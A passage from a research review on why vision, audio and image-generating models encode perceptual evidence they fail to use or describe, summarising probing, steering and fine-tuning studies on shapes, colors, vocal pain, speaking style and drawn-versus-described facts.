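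Zhang therefore trained another probe on the vector at the position where the model produces its answer. This probe could use only the information the model had gathered at that position. On squiggles, it scored 64% and the model scored 41%. This 23-point gap is much smaller than the 59-point gap found with the earlier probe.

The gap between the model's answers and the probe's was also almost the same for nameable shapes as for squiggles. After a correction for the model's preference for certain letters, it was 19.0 points for nameable shapes and 21.3 for squiggles. Names improved the model's answers and the probe's by similar amounts.

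This is a serious objection to the idea that missing names cause the gap, but the two studies are hard to compare. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 99.7% of familiar shapes in Shahgir and colleagues' format, which left almost no room for a gap, but only 63% in Zhang's. In Zhang's format, the model could name the reference shape and find a named shape among the options, but often failed when it had to do both in one step. Zhang compared named and unnamed cases only for synthetic shapes, so the contrast between pedals and unnamed joints in photographs still stands.

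In Zhang's results for photographs, a probe of the regions beat the probe at the answer position by 16.3 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the probe at the answer position did no better than the model itself. So the gap arises mostly because the model fails to find the match, even though its vectors contain the information needed to do so, rather than because it fails to report a match it has found.

With squiggles, the result of the comparison does reach the answer position, but the model does not seem to use it. Removing the signal the probe had found, or making it four times as strong, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. An explanation based on this signal would therefore not faithfully explain the model's answer, even if it named the right shape.

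Zhang also improved matching in photographs without teaching any names. Attention heads let one position in the sequence take in information from another. Training only the 32 heads that did most to connect the two pictures raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing those particular heads.

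*DepthLM* also supports the view that location is part of the difficulty. It trained vision-language models to estimate distances using only text answers, and they reached the accuracy of specialized vision models. One of the two main obstacles was getting the model to identify which pixel the question referred to. The researchers solved this by marking the pixel in the picture.

### Mistakes about things that have names

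A model may call a red traffic light green, an error that missing names cannot explain. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied such errors in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about the color, material and shape of objects in photographs. Their probe used the logit lens to check whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above competing words in the vectors for the object. It also checked whether the model had located the object.

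By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let *s* be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The probe should report no evidence in most of the remaining errors, so

P(none found) ≥ (1 − s) · P(none found | evidence absent)

Nobody knows the last term, because nobody knows in which images the evidence is absent. Veikherman and colleagues replaced it with the rate at which the probe found nothing after they added noise to the object, and assumed that the true rate is at least as high. Rearranging gives

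s ≥ 1 − P(none found) / P(none found after noise)

The probe found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that noise raised that share to about 69%, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is about 0.775. The bound for Qwen was 61.0%.

The researchers then increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, even though the researchers had given the model the object's location.

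Counting errors follow a similar pattern. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen models on pictures altered so that the true count differed from the familiar one, like the three-legged chicken mentioned earlier. When the models gave the familiar number, a probe at an earlier layer had strongly favored the true number in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In those cases, the model had a word for the true number, but its later layers shifted toward the familiar one.

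Much stronger models still make visual errors that have nothing to do with vocabulary. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In one scene, a cube near the camera looks wider than a gap farther away but would easily fit through it. All three models said the cube would not fit, but they answered correctly when they also received a map of the scene from above. With the objects' coordinates and exact definitions of each relation, they answered at least 99% of the questions correctly, so they could reason about the layout but did not recover it properly from the picture.

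More reasoning helped only partly. When the apparent widths were misleading, GPT-5.5's judgment of whether an object would fit was correct 33% of the time at low reasoning effort and 57% at high effort. A model that makes this mistake could explain its answer in common words by saying that the cube is wider than the gap, which would be true of the picture but false of the scene.

Dan found that a probe could read the objects' positions on the ground from two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, about as accurately as exact measurements of the image would allow. But when the models wrote out the positions, they reduced the scene's depth relative to its width to about a quarter and a third of the true value, respectively.

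### Failing to see and failing to know

A wrong answer about a picture may also have little to do with vision. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions that need both recognition and factual knowledge, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. They dropped every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image.

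They checked recognition with questions such as "Is the insect in the image a Pale Tussock Moth?" The model had to answer yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. If it recognized the insect but got the original question wrong, they repeated that question with the insect's name in it. A correct answer this time meant the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture, while a second wrong answer meant it lacked the fact.

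The table gives the range across the four models as a share of all questions:

| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognized it, but needed the name to retrieve the fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognized it, but lacked the fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Missing knowledge was the most common outcome on both sets of questions. In these cases, even a complete and accurate description of what the model saw would not explain why its answer was wrong. In one example, a model accepted the name Pale Tussock Moth but said the insect came from the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Europe and Asia.

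The errors that disappeared once the question included the name are harder to interpret. Confirming a name is easier than producing it, and the wrong names came from randomly chosen species of the same broad type. A model might therefore pass the test with an impression of the moth too rough to distinguish it from similar species. Adding the name would then make up for the visual detail the model had missed, so errors that look like failures to retrieve a fact would be partly due to not seeing the moth in enough detail.

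## Audio models: what the sound contains and what the model reports

Speech is useful for finding out what evidence a model relies on because people can say the same words in different ways. If two recordings contain the same words and differ only in the voice, a model needs the sound to tell them apart. It is harder to keep the nameable content of a photograph fixed while changing everything else. Researchers call evidence from the words lexical and evidence from the voice acoustic.

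Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, traced pain in a speaker's voice from the recording to the model's answer. The models recognized pain almost perfectly when the speaker mentioned it, but not at all when only the voice showed it. It is less clear how much of this failure comes from failing to detect the vocal cues and how much from failing to use them.

### Pain in the words and pain in the voice

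The recordings come from the TAME-Pain dataset. Participants held a hand in painfully cold water (0 to 4 °C) or, as a control, in warm water. Meanwhile, they read out Harvard sentences, which are unrelated to pain, and stated their pain level on a scale from 1 to 10. After dropping noisy clips, Li and colleagues had 4,658 recordings from 51 speakers: 3,802 neutral sentences and 856 spoken ratings. They counted levels 1 to 3 as no pain and levels 4 to 10 as pain.

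They gave the clips to seven models. For the closed models, they used the versions available in September 2026. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on clips with pain and its accuracy on clips without it. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Neutral sentence | Spoken rating | Choosing between two clips | With 20 labeled examples |
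|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-mini | 48.1% | 98.7% | 48.6% | 52.8% |
| gpt-realtime | 49.6% | 98.9% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 99.2% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 99.7% | 52.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.8% | 98.8% | 50.5% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 50.2% | 99.5% | 51.9% | 49.1% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 50.0% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% |

In the third test, the model received clips of the same speaker reading the same neutral sentence with and without pain, and had to pick the clip with pain. In the fourth, it first received 20 labeled clips of the speaker's voice. Neither the direct comparison nor the labeled clips helped much.

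The errors look like response biases. Most models answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence. When choosing between two clips, gpt-realtime picked the second all 208 times. It also answered "pain" for 85.0% of the pain-free neutral clips, compared with 6.3% when it received only their transcripts. The sound evidently affected this model's answers, but not in a way that tracked pain.

### Emotion, age and other properties of a voice

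Models do somewhat better with emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 questions that uses four kinds of recordings. In the first, the words are neutral and only the voice expresses an emotion. In the second, the words and the voice agree, and in the third they conflict, as in sarcasm. The fourth contains laughs, sighs and other sounds without words.

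A model that favors one answer can score well by accident, so Chen and colleagues calculated what each model would score if its answers had nothing to do with the recordings:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i*, and qᵢ is the share of recordings that express it. When the models received only the neutral transcripts, "neutral" was always the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, but its expected accuracy was also 96.6%, because it nearly always answered "neutral".

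On recordings of the neutral sentences spoken with emotion, five models scored between 16.5% and 34.9%, against expected accuracies of 10.7% to 12.8%. Most of the models got some information from the voice, but Chen and colleagues' conclusion that such models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen" fairly describes how weak the results are. Adding the transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 34.9% to 41.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-Omni from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the words were already in the recording. On laughs and sighs, no model scored above 22.7%, while always naming the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%.

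The words mislead models more when they make a false claim about the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 questions about synthetic speech in which, for example, an elderly voice says "I am a child". On average, 12 models gave the answer that matched the voice 15.3% of the time and the one that matched the words 64.3% of the time. When the researchers played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch and volume, GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 43.9%. So the model could use the voice to some extent when no intelligible words contradicted it. Li and colleagues also cite ParA-LLM (Anand and colleagues, 2026) as documenting gaps across a broader set of speaker and acoustic attributes.

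But competition from the words cannot fully explain the pain results. In the two-clip test, both clips contain the same words, so the words cannot favor either clip.

### How much of the pain is audible

Li and colleagues tested whether this could be because the recordings contain no sign of pain, and found a real but modest signal. Of the 88 standard acoustic measurements they took of each clip, 34 varied with the speaker's pain. Loudness had the strongest relationship, with a correlation of 0.41 within speakers. A conventional classifier that used all 88 measurements reached a balanced accuracy of 65.7% on speakers who were not in its training data.

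A probe on the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-Omni did better, at 74.1%. The probe was a small neural network that read the whole sequence of vectors, and a linear probe scored 68.8%. The 74.1% result is the study's main evidence that the model contains information it doesn't report, but both probes worked best on the output of the first of the encoder's 32 blocks, where the model has barely begun to process the sound. The result therefore shows mainly that pain is audible in the recording, and gives little evidence about what reaches the language model.

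The study also doesn't show how well people can recognize pain in these sentences. Its three human listeners judged pitch, loudness and similar cues.

### Which cues fade with depth

Li and colleagues then trained probes at successive layers. Probe accuracy on neutral sentences peaked in the first encoder blocks and declined steadily through the rest of the encoder and the language model. Accuracy on spoken ratings rose to nearly 100% within the encoder and stayed there. Kimi-Audio showed the same pattern.

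Li and colleagues also tried to recover the acoustic measurements themselves. Loudness and pitch were easy to recover from the early layers and much harder from the language model. Voice quality (including breathiness) and variation in pitch were hard to recover at every layer. They suggest that training is responsible. Both encoders began as copies of Whisper, which learned to transcribe speech, and a transcript doesn't depend on how loudly someone speaks.

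Speaking style does not fade in this way. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, probed the same Qwen2.5-Omni model for seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered speech. Accuracy rose through the encoder to a peak of about 85% around layer 22 and was still 74% at the last layer of the language model, compared with 14% for guessing. The results of the two studies may differ because a whisper changes almost everything about a voice, while pain changes it slightly. The recordings in the style study also came from only four speakers.

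Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, similarly found that cues can survive to the late layers of the language model. They tested four audio language models on recordings that differed in emotion or in whether the intonation marked a question or a statement. In eight of eleven combinations of model and contrast, the logit lens could distinguish the categories in those layers.

The best evidence that fading matters comes from a change that Pang and colleagues made to two models. Their probes of Audio Flamingo 3 had found that the middle layers of the encoder often held more readable information about pitch, volume and speed than the last layer did. Normally the language model receives only the output of the last layer. The researchers added a module that passes on a mixture of several layers and adjusts the mixture to the question. They then trained the models on other datasets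 and tested them on VoxParadox:

| Training | Audio Flamingo 3, pitch | Audio Flamingo 3, all tasks | Qwen2-Audio, pitch | Qwen2-Audio, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 17.4% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the last encoder layer | 23.0% | 34.8% | 36.5% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning with several encoder layers | 83.0% | 60.0% | 99.5% | 68.7% |

Further training that rewarded the models for preferring the acoustically correct option raised Audio Flamingo 3 to 65.2%.

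Fine-tuning helped even with the last layer alone, as it did in Billa's emotion experiment, but for pitch it helped far more when the language model also received earlier layers. Supplying two earlier layers without training the language model raised accuracy only from 17.4% to 19.8%. So these models lost some of the acoustic evidence before it reached the language model and failed to use some of what did reach it. However, Audio Flamingo 3 compared speaking speeds more accurately with the last layer alone (81.0% against 63.5%).

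### When models describe a tone of voice

A multiple-choice answer shows only part of what a model could say about a voice. Koduru and colleagues also asked three models to describe the tone of each recording in their own words, and sorted the descriptions into categories. The descriptions matched the speaking style 19.7% of the time for Qwen2-Audio, 22.6% for Chroma-4B and 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

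A probe could identify the speaking style with 78 to 80% accuracy at every layer of Qwen2-Audio's language model, and the model had words for the style. Yet it correctly described only 1.2% of the whispered recordings, while Qwen2.5-Omni correctly described 93.9%. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughing and whispering. A reader would take "angry" as a description of the voice, but it probably came from the words spoken.

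Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training, which included generating speech as well as text. This is plausible, since a model needs to represent expression to speak expressively. But Qwen2.5-Omni is also newer than Qwen2-Audio and has a different adapter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training it to generate speech.

Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad recording as "sleepy". The researchers call this a success of perception and a failure of vocabulary, but the model's vocabulary certainly includes "sad". Although the test counts "sleepy" as a mistake, the word may give a reader more information about the sound than "sad" would, because it suggests slow, quiet speech.

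Peng and Nuchged measured how much of a cue reaches the answer by comparing three conditions. The model received the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a written statement of the cue, such as the speaker's emotion. They then calculated

recovery = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript)

where each term is the share of cases of the relevant category that the model identified. If a model identifies 20% of angry sentences from the transcript, 50% from the recording and 80% when the prompt states the emotion, its recovery is 50%. In seven of the eleven combinations, the model did worse with the recording than with the written cue, even though the logit lens could read the cue inside the model.

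Changing the internal vectors also shifted the answers, but it pushed the model toward one category whether or not that category was correct. The shift therefore did not show that the model had the right answer internally and failed to report it. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports that amplifying the audio signal inside models did not restore answers based on the voice. Copying values from later layers into earlier ones also failed, even on conflicts over spoken words, where *Who Wins the Conflict?* had found a benefit from a similar change.

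### Hearing a large change

In the third stage of the pain study, Li and colleagues tested whether models could detect the cues. For each cue, such as pitch, they made two versions of each of 100 neutral recordings, one with much more of the cue than the other, and asked the models which version had more. The table shows the results for four of the seven models. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Pitch | Loudness | Brightness | Variation in pitch | Variation in loudness |
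|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 93% | 87% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 90% | 91% | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83% | 95% | 91% | 51% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 60% | 52% | 44% | 49% | 49% |

The other three models were close to guessing on almost every cue.

Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger models perceive most cues but do not use them to recognize pain. The test doesn't quite support this, because the two versions differed by about 16 standard deviations of the speaker's normal variation in pitch and about 31 in loudness. The correlation of 0.41 means that a speaker whose pain is one standard deviation above their own average is only about 0.4 standard deviations louder. Gemini 3.1 Pro can detect a 40-decibel difference, but it may have missed the much smaller difference that pain makes.

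The result for Qwen2.5-Omni is easier to interpret. A regression on its last layers recovered about half of the variation in pitch (an R² of about 0.5), but the model could barely tell which of two clips had the higher pitch when they were 16 semitones apart. The model therefore has an accessibility gap for pitch, a cue that has a common name.

Two of the scores for variation in loudness, 38% and 36%, are too far below 50% to be the result of guessing. Those models seem to have detected a difference between the clips but usually got its direction wrong. A sentence stating such an answer would name the right cue but the wrong direction.

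### Giving the model the measurements

In the last stage, Li and colleagues added eight acoustic measurements of each clip to the prompt, with a short definition of each. The table gives balanced accuracy for choosing which of two clips was recorded under pain:

| Model | Recordings | Recordings and measurements | Measurements alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-realtime-mini | 48.6% | 66.3% | 77.4% |
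| gpt-realtime | 50.0% | 53.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.9% | 71.6% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.4% | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.5% | 55.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 51.9% | 69.7% | 76.9% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 49.0% | 68.3% | not tested |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gain, 32 points, when it was also given the transcripts. The language models had evidently learned enough about how pain affects a voice to interpret the numbers, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why they failed with the recordings.

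All six models that could take the measurements without the recordings scored 7 to 14 points higher than when they were given both. Across all the tests with two clips or 20 examples, including those with three levels of pain, measurements alone gave better results in 18 of 24 comparisons. The measurements did not help the models hear the cue, because if they had, adding the recordings should have improved the results. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own representation of the sound may conflict with the measurements. The recordings may also bring back habits such as choosing the second clip.

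If Gemini justified its choice by writing that the second clip was louder, that explanation could be true and even faithful, since loudness was among the numbers in the prompt. But the reader would learn only what the software measured, not what the model detected in the audio.

The measurements did not meaningfully improve the performance of the four models tested when there was only a single recording. A loudness value is hard to interpret unless you know how loudly the person usually speaks. The test with two clips provided that comparison, and the conventional classifier used measurements adjusted for each speaker's average.

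The approach carried over only partly to emotion. On the neutral sentences from LISTEN, with a neutral clip for reference, the measurements raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 28.8% to 35.9% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 28.2% to 27.1%.

### Verbal cues for emotion

Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026), in *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, gave models a recording along with a description of its sound in words instead of numbers, and asked them to name the emotion. Their software described each recording's energy, pitch, brightness, dynamics, formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) and voice quality. It assigned each feature except voice quality one of five levels, such as "very low" or "very high", by comparing the recording with others in the dataset.

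On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted English dialogues, the words raised Audio Flamingo 3's balanced accuracy from 75.4% to 77.6% and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 54.1% to 58.2%. On recordings of German children talking to a robot, accuracy in the final test rose by 1.0 to 2.8 points but stayed below 27%, where guessing would score 20%.

The researchers then gave Audio Flamingo 3 incorrect descriptions of the IEMOCAP recordings:

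| Description in the prompt | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Correct | 77.6% |
| Taken from another recording | 76.0% |
| Reversed, so that "very low" became "very high" | 75.8% |
| Random | 75.9% |

Accuracy was very slightly higher with wrong descriptions than with none. About half a point of the gain therefore seems to come from the format of the prompt, and the rest from the content of the descriptions. Tsangko and colleagues infer that the model combines the words with the sound instead of relying on the words alone.

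The pain results seem to show the opposite, since there the recording made good measurements less useful. The difference probably comes from how well each model could already use the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.4% on emotion without help, so relying on the recording made sense. The models in the pain study were at chance, so they could get nothing from the recording that would add to the measurements or outweigh them.

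The words in the IEMOCAP recordings, rather than the voice, may have kept Audio Flamingo 3 from being misled. The words often reveal the emotion, and the study did not separate their effect from that of the voice. A model that pays little attention to the descriptions, right or wrong, would also show small effects. To compare the studies directly, researchers would need to give models false measurements in the pain test and test the emotion descriptions without the recordings.

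The format may matter too. The label "very low energy" describes a recording relative to others, which a raw loudness value does not. For a reader who doesn't know the loudness scale, a coarse label can be more useful than an exact number, even though it contains less information.

### What an explanation could report

Li and colleagues asked the models for a single letter, so their study doesn't show what reasons the models would give. It does limit what those reasons could truthfully include, because a longer explanation cannot recover a cue that is missing from the vectors that reach the language model. At best, the model could report the speaker's words, state that they don't mention pain, and add that it cannot judge pain from the voice.

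The model could also write that the speaker sounds louder and more strained than usual. The tests with measurements show that these models can connect vocal changes with pain, so they could produce such a sentence without detecting any such change in the audio. The sentence would sometimes be true of the recording, because people in pain tend to speak louder. But the loudness, like the real chip in the rim of the mug, would have had no effect on the answer.

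Training might improve reports of cues that survive in part, such as pitch in Qwen2.5-Omni. Training the language model alone probably cannot improve reports of cues that are hard to recover from any layer, such as voice quality. Those would need a different encoder or a separate measuring instrument, and an explanation based on an instrument can include only what its designers chose to measure.

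## What models can draw but not describe

A probe can show that a detail is readable from a model's vectors, but not that the model can use it. Drawings can show this for unified models, which are multimodal models that produce images as well as text. If a unified model draws something correctly from memory, it has learned what the thing looks like and can use that knowledge. If it then fails to describe the same thing, the reason cannot be that it never learned the details.

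In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a commercial product and two open models. They named it after aphasia, the inability to produce or understand language. The name is slightly misleading, because the models write fluently but get the details wrong.

### Nine film posters

In August 2025, Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. In separate conversations, they asked it to describe the same posters accurately, without mentioning anything that wasn't in them. ChatGPT-5 had no picture to look at and did not search the web.

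Claude Opus 4.1 compared the images and descriptions with the originals and produced a single list of requirements for each poster. The researchers checked the lists by hand. For the second Harry Potter film, one requirement was that Harry should be holding the Sword of Gryffindor. Another was that Snape should not appear, because the description had wrongly included him. The description also gave Harry a lit wand instead of the sword and added Dumbledore, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix. On average, the descriptions failed 45% of the requirements and the images failed about 6%.

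The paper gives full counts for one of its three rounds of grading. Added up over the nine posters, they are:

| Error | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required detail | 19 of 122 | 3 of 122 |
| Got a required detail wrong | 24 of 122 | 3 of 122 |
| Included an invented detail from the list | 20 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The gap is real, but 45% overstates it, partly because of the last row. That row's list of invented details came from mistakes the grader had already found in the outputs, nearly all of them in the descriptions. Without the row, the descriptions failed 35% of the requirements and the images failed 5%. Omissions are also easier to excuse in a description than in a picture, but the descriptions still got eight times as many details wrong as the images did.

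The study doesn't show how common such gaps are. Aerni and colleagues chose posters that ChatGPT-5 had memorized well, and when it produced several images, they kept the most accurate one. They left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4 because none of them could reproduce the posters.

OpenAI has also not published how ChatGPT-5 makes images. If a separate model draws the posters, the language model may never have learned what they look like. Aerni and colleagues think images and text share internal representations, since ChatGPT-5 can edit a picture accurately over several messages, but this evidence is indirect.

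### Faces and patterns with made-up names

To avoid this uncertainty, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion). They created portraits of 600 fictional people, one for every combination of four eye colors, six hair colors, five hairstyles and five accessories. Each person received a random name, such as Halsey Welson, and the models learned to draw the portrait when given the name.

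Afterwards, the researchers checked the four attributes in the models' drawings and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same attributes. The drawings were correct about three times as often as the answers, which were barely better than guessing (about 20%).

During training, only the language model's weights could change. The components that convert images to and from its vectors stayed fixed, so they could not have stored the faces. Everything the models learned about Halsey Welson had to be in the language model, which also writes the text. This rules out the explanation that was still possible for ChatGPT-5, that one component stores information about the picture and another writes the text. Drawing and writing could still use different weights within the language model.

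A lack of words cannot explain the failure either, because the correct answer was always among the options. Harmon is generally poor at text tasks, so the researchers also asked it the same questions after giving it descriptions of the faces, with the attributes in German. It then did clearly better than guessing, which it mostly had not done when given only the name.

In another experiment, Aerni and colleagues gave made-up names to seven shapes, six colors, five background patterns and four positions. They trained the models on 80% of the 840 possible combinations. The models could then draw most of the others correctly, so they had not simply memorized whole pictures. But they did poorly when asked which ordinary word matched each made-up one. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its drawings, yet its answers about the position words were worse than the 25% expected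 from guessing. On the shape words it did slightly better than guessing, with about 23% correct against 14%.

The most serious objection is that the training examples only went from a name to a picture, and none required the models to describe what they had learned. Aerni and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a language model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They suggest a similar cause for the film posters, since websites often show a poster next to the film's title but rarely describe it in detail. If so, modal aphasia results from the kind of examples in the training data and may not be a fixed limit on what a model can put into words. The researchers also warn that safety training on text alone may not cover what a model can draw.

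### Can training or drawing first help?

In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three other unified models and tried to close the gap. They invented 350 facts, such as that a player called Arvenbrock wears the number 10. The models learned each fact by drawing. The captions named the player, but the number appeared only in the pictures.

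The table shows how often the models drew the facts correctly and how often they stated them correctly. Guessing would get about 16% of the stated answers right.

| | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew the fact | 31.4% | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| Stated the fact | 8.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| Stated it after training with text questions | 15.4% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Stated it after training with pictures and text together | 17.1% | 26.9% | 28.6% |
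| Drew a picture first, then stated it | 20.6% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

The gap was widest for jersey numbers. SenseNova-U1 drew the right number on 88% of the jerseys and never once stated it correctly.

Li and colleagues then trained the models further on half of the invented people and things and tested them on the other half. Some of the training examples were plain questions and answers. In others, the model drew the person or thing, commented on its own picture and then answered. All three models had a higher average when these mixed examples were added than with text questions alone, but only GLM-Omni clearly benefited. Out of 175 test questions, it answered 25 more correctly, compared with three more for BAGEL and one more for SenseNova-U1. GLM-Omni's score fell to 13.7% when the researchers kept the mixed examples but stopped training the model on the pictures in them.

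Letting the trained models draw before they answered helped all three. GLM-Omni went from stating none of the jersey numbers to 36% of them, presumably by reading them off its own drawings. Aerni and colleagues had similarly told ChatGPT-5 to visualize each poster before describing it, but it could not produce an image while reasoning, and its descriptions still contained far more errors than its drawings. Models may need to produce an actual picture to benefit, although drawing first did not help any of the three trained models state the title of an invented book.

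Models can have just as much trouble drawing what they learn through text. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught three models about 100 new or altered facts, for example that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. Training on either text answers or drawings barely changed the models' output in the other form.

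Unified models are not always better at drawing than at answering in text. On world-knowledge questions that allow either kind of answer, BAGEL was right 88.2% of the time in text and 58.5% in images. Such questions can often be answered in text with just a name, whereas describing a film poster requires many visual details.

### Memory and pictures in view

All of these experiments test description from memory, so they bear only indirectly on explanations. A model that explains its answer about a photograph still has the photograph's vectors in its context, whereas the models that described Halsey Welson had only a name. The model with the photograph may therefore do better, just as a person who can't describe a banknote from memory may describe it well while holding it.

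*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tests something closer to a model explaining an answer. The researchers trained models on computer-generated scenes and removed one color or shape from all the captions and questions about images, but kept it in the requests for drawings. They then showed the models a scene and asked about that color or shape. The models did about as badly as others that had never encountered it in training at all.

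The filter helps explain this failure because it also removed the word from the answers used in training. A model that has seen "yellow" only in requests for drawings has never practiced using it as an answer. Learning to draw the color or shape still helped later. When the researchers put the missing examples back, these models learned to answer the questions faster than the others, and their accuracy averaged over training was 13 to 27 points higher.

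### Picturing what a text describes

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, asked whether learning to process images helps a model with text that describes a picture. They wrote short programs that draw up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, one line at a time and in shuffled order. A model had to count the shapes of each kind, either from the finished picture or from the code. Both contain enough information to count the shapes, but counting is much easier from the picture.

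The researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral with the text-only language models that each was built from. The vision-language models did well with the pictures but far worse with the code, where they did about as badly as the text-only models. When the largest Qwen models reasoned step by step, they could often work out the total number of shapes by following closed loops of lines, but they could not reliably tell rectangles from trapeziums.

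Probes gave the same result. The vectors that the vision-language models computed from the code predicted the number of each shape no better than the text-only models' vectors did, and they were no easier to match with a vision model's vectors for the corresponding pictures.

Singh and colleagues then tried self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate vectors that it computes itself under better conditions. They made two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The teacher received the picture and did not change. The student received the code and learned to produce the same vectors as the teacher at the position where the answer begins. If h_T and h_S are the teacher's and student's vectors at one layer, each scaled to length 1, training reduces

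‖h_S − h_T‖²

averaged over all the layers. The researchers gave neither copy the counting task or the correct counts during this training.

The student became better at counting shapes from code. It trained on scenes with at most four shapes but also improved on scenes with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.1%.

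The experiment shows that the model could extract more from the code than its original training had taught it to. It is weaker evidence that the student "visualizes" the scene, as the researchers put it. The training pictures contained only rectangles and trapeziums, so the student may have learned a way of sorting lines into those two shapes that wouldn't work for anything else. A test on other kinds of drawing would help settle this.

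### Verbal overshadowing in people

Aerni and colleagues point to a related effect in human memory. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup, an effect known as verbal overshadowing.

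Replications have found the effect, but it is smaller than it first appeared. The *Registered Replication Report* (2014) describes two sets of replications by many laboratories. When participants described the robber 20 minutes after the video and just before the lineup, as in the original experiment, the difference was 16 points. When they described him immediately after the video, it was only 4. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, notes that participants in the replications who described the robber were more likely to say that he wasn't in the lineup, but no more likely to pick the wrong man.

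Describing a face can even help people recognize it. According to *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), a description is more likely to help when people give it soon after seeing the face and take the recognition test much later.

Verbal overshadowing is only loosely parallel to modal aphasia. It concerns how describing a face affects later recognition of it, whereas Aerni and colleagues tested drawing and describing in separate conversations, so neither could interfere with the other. A closer parallel to verbal overshadowing is the model that became worse at matching squiggles when it first reasoned about them in words.

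## Whether explanations name the evidence that changed the answer

A model that can describe a feature of a picture may still leave it out when explaining an answer that depended on it, or cite a feature that had no effect. To catch either error, researchers need independent evidence of what affected the answer. They can plant a cue that sways the model, edit the feature that the explanation cites, or calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. In tests with planted cues, models often fail to mention what changed their answers, particularly when it was something in the picture. It is much harder to establish why they leave it out.

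### Planted cues

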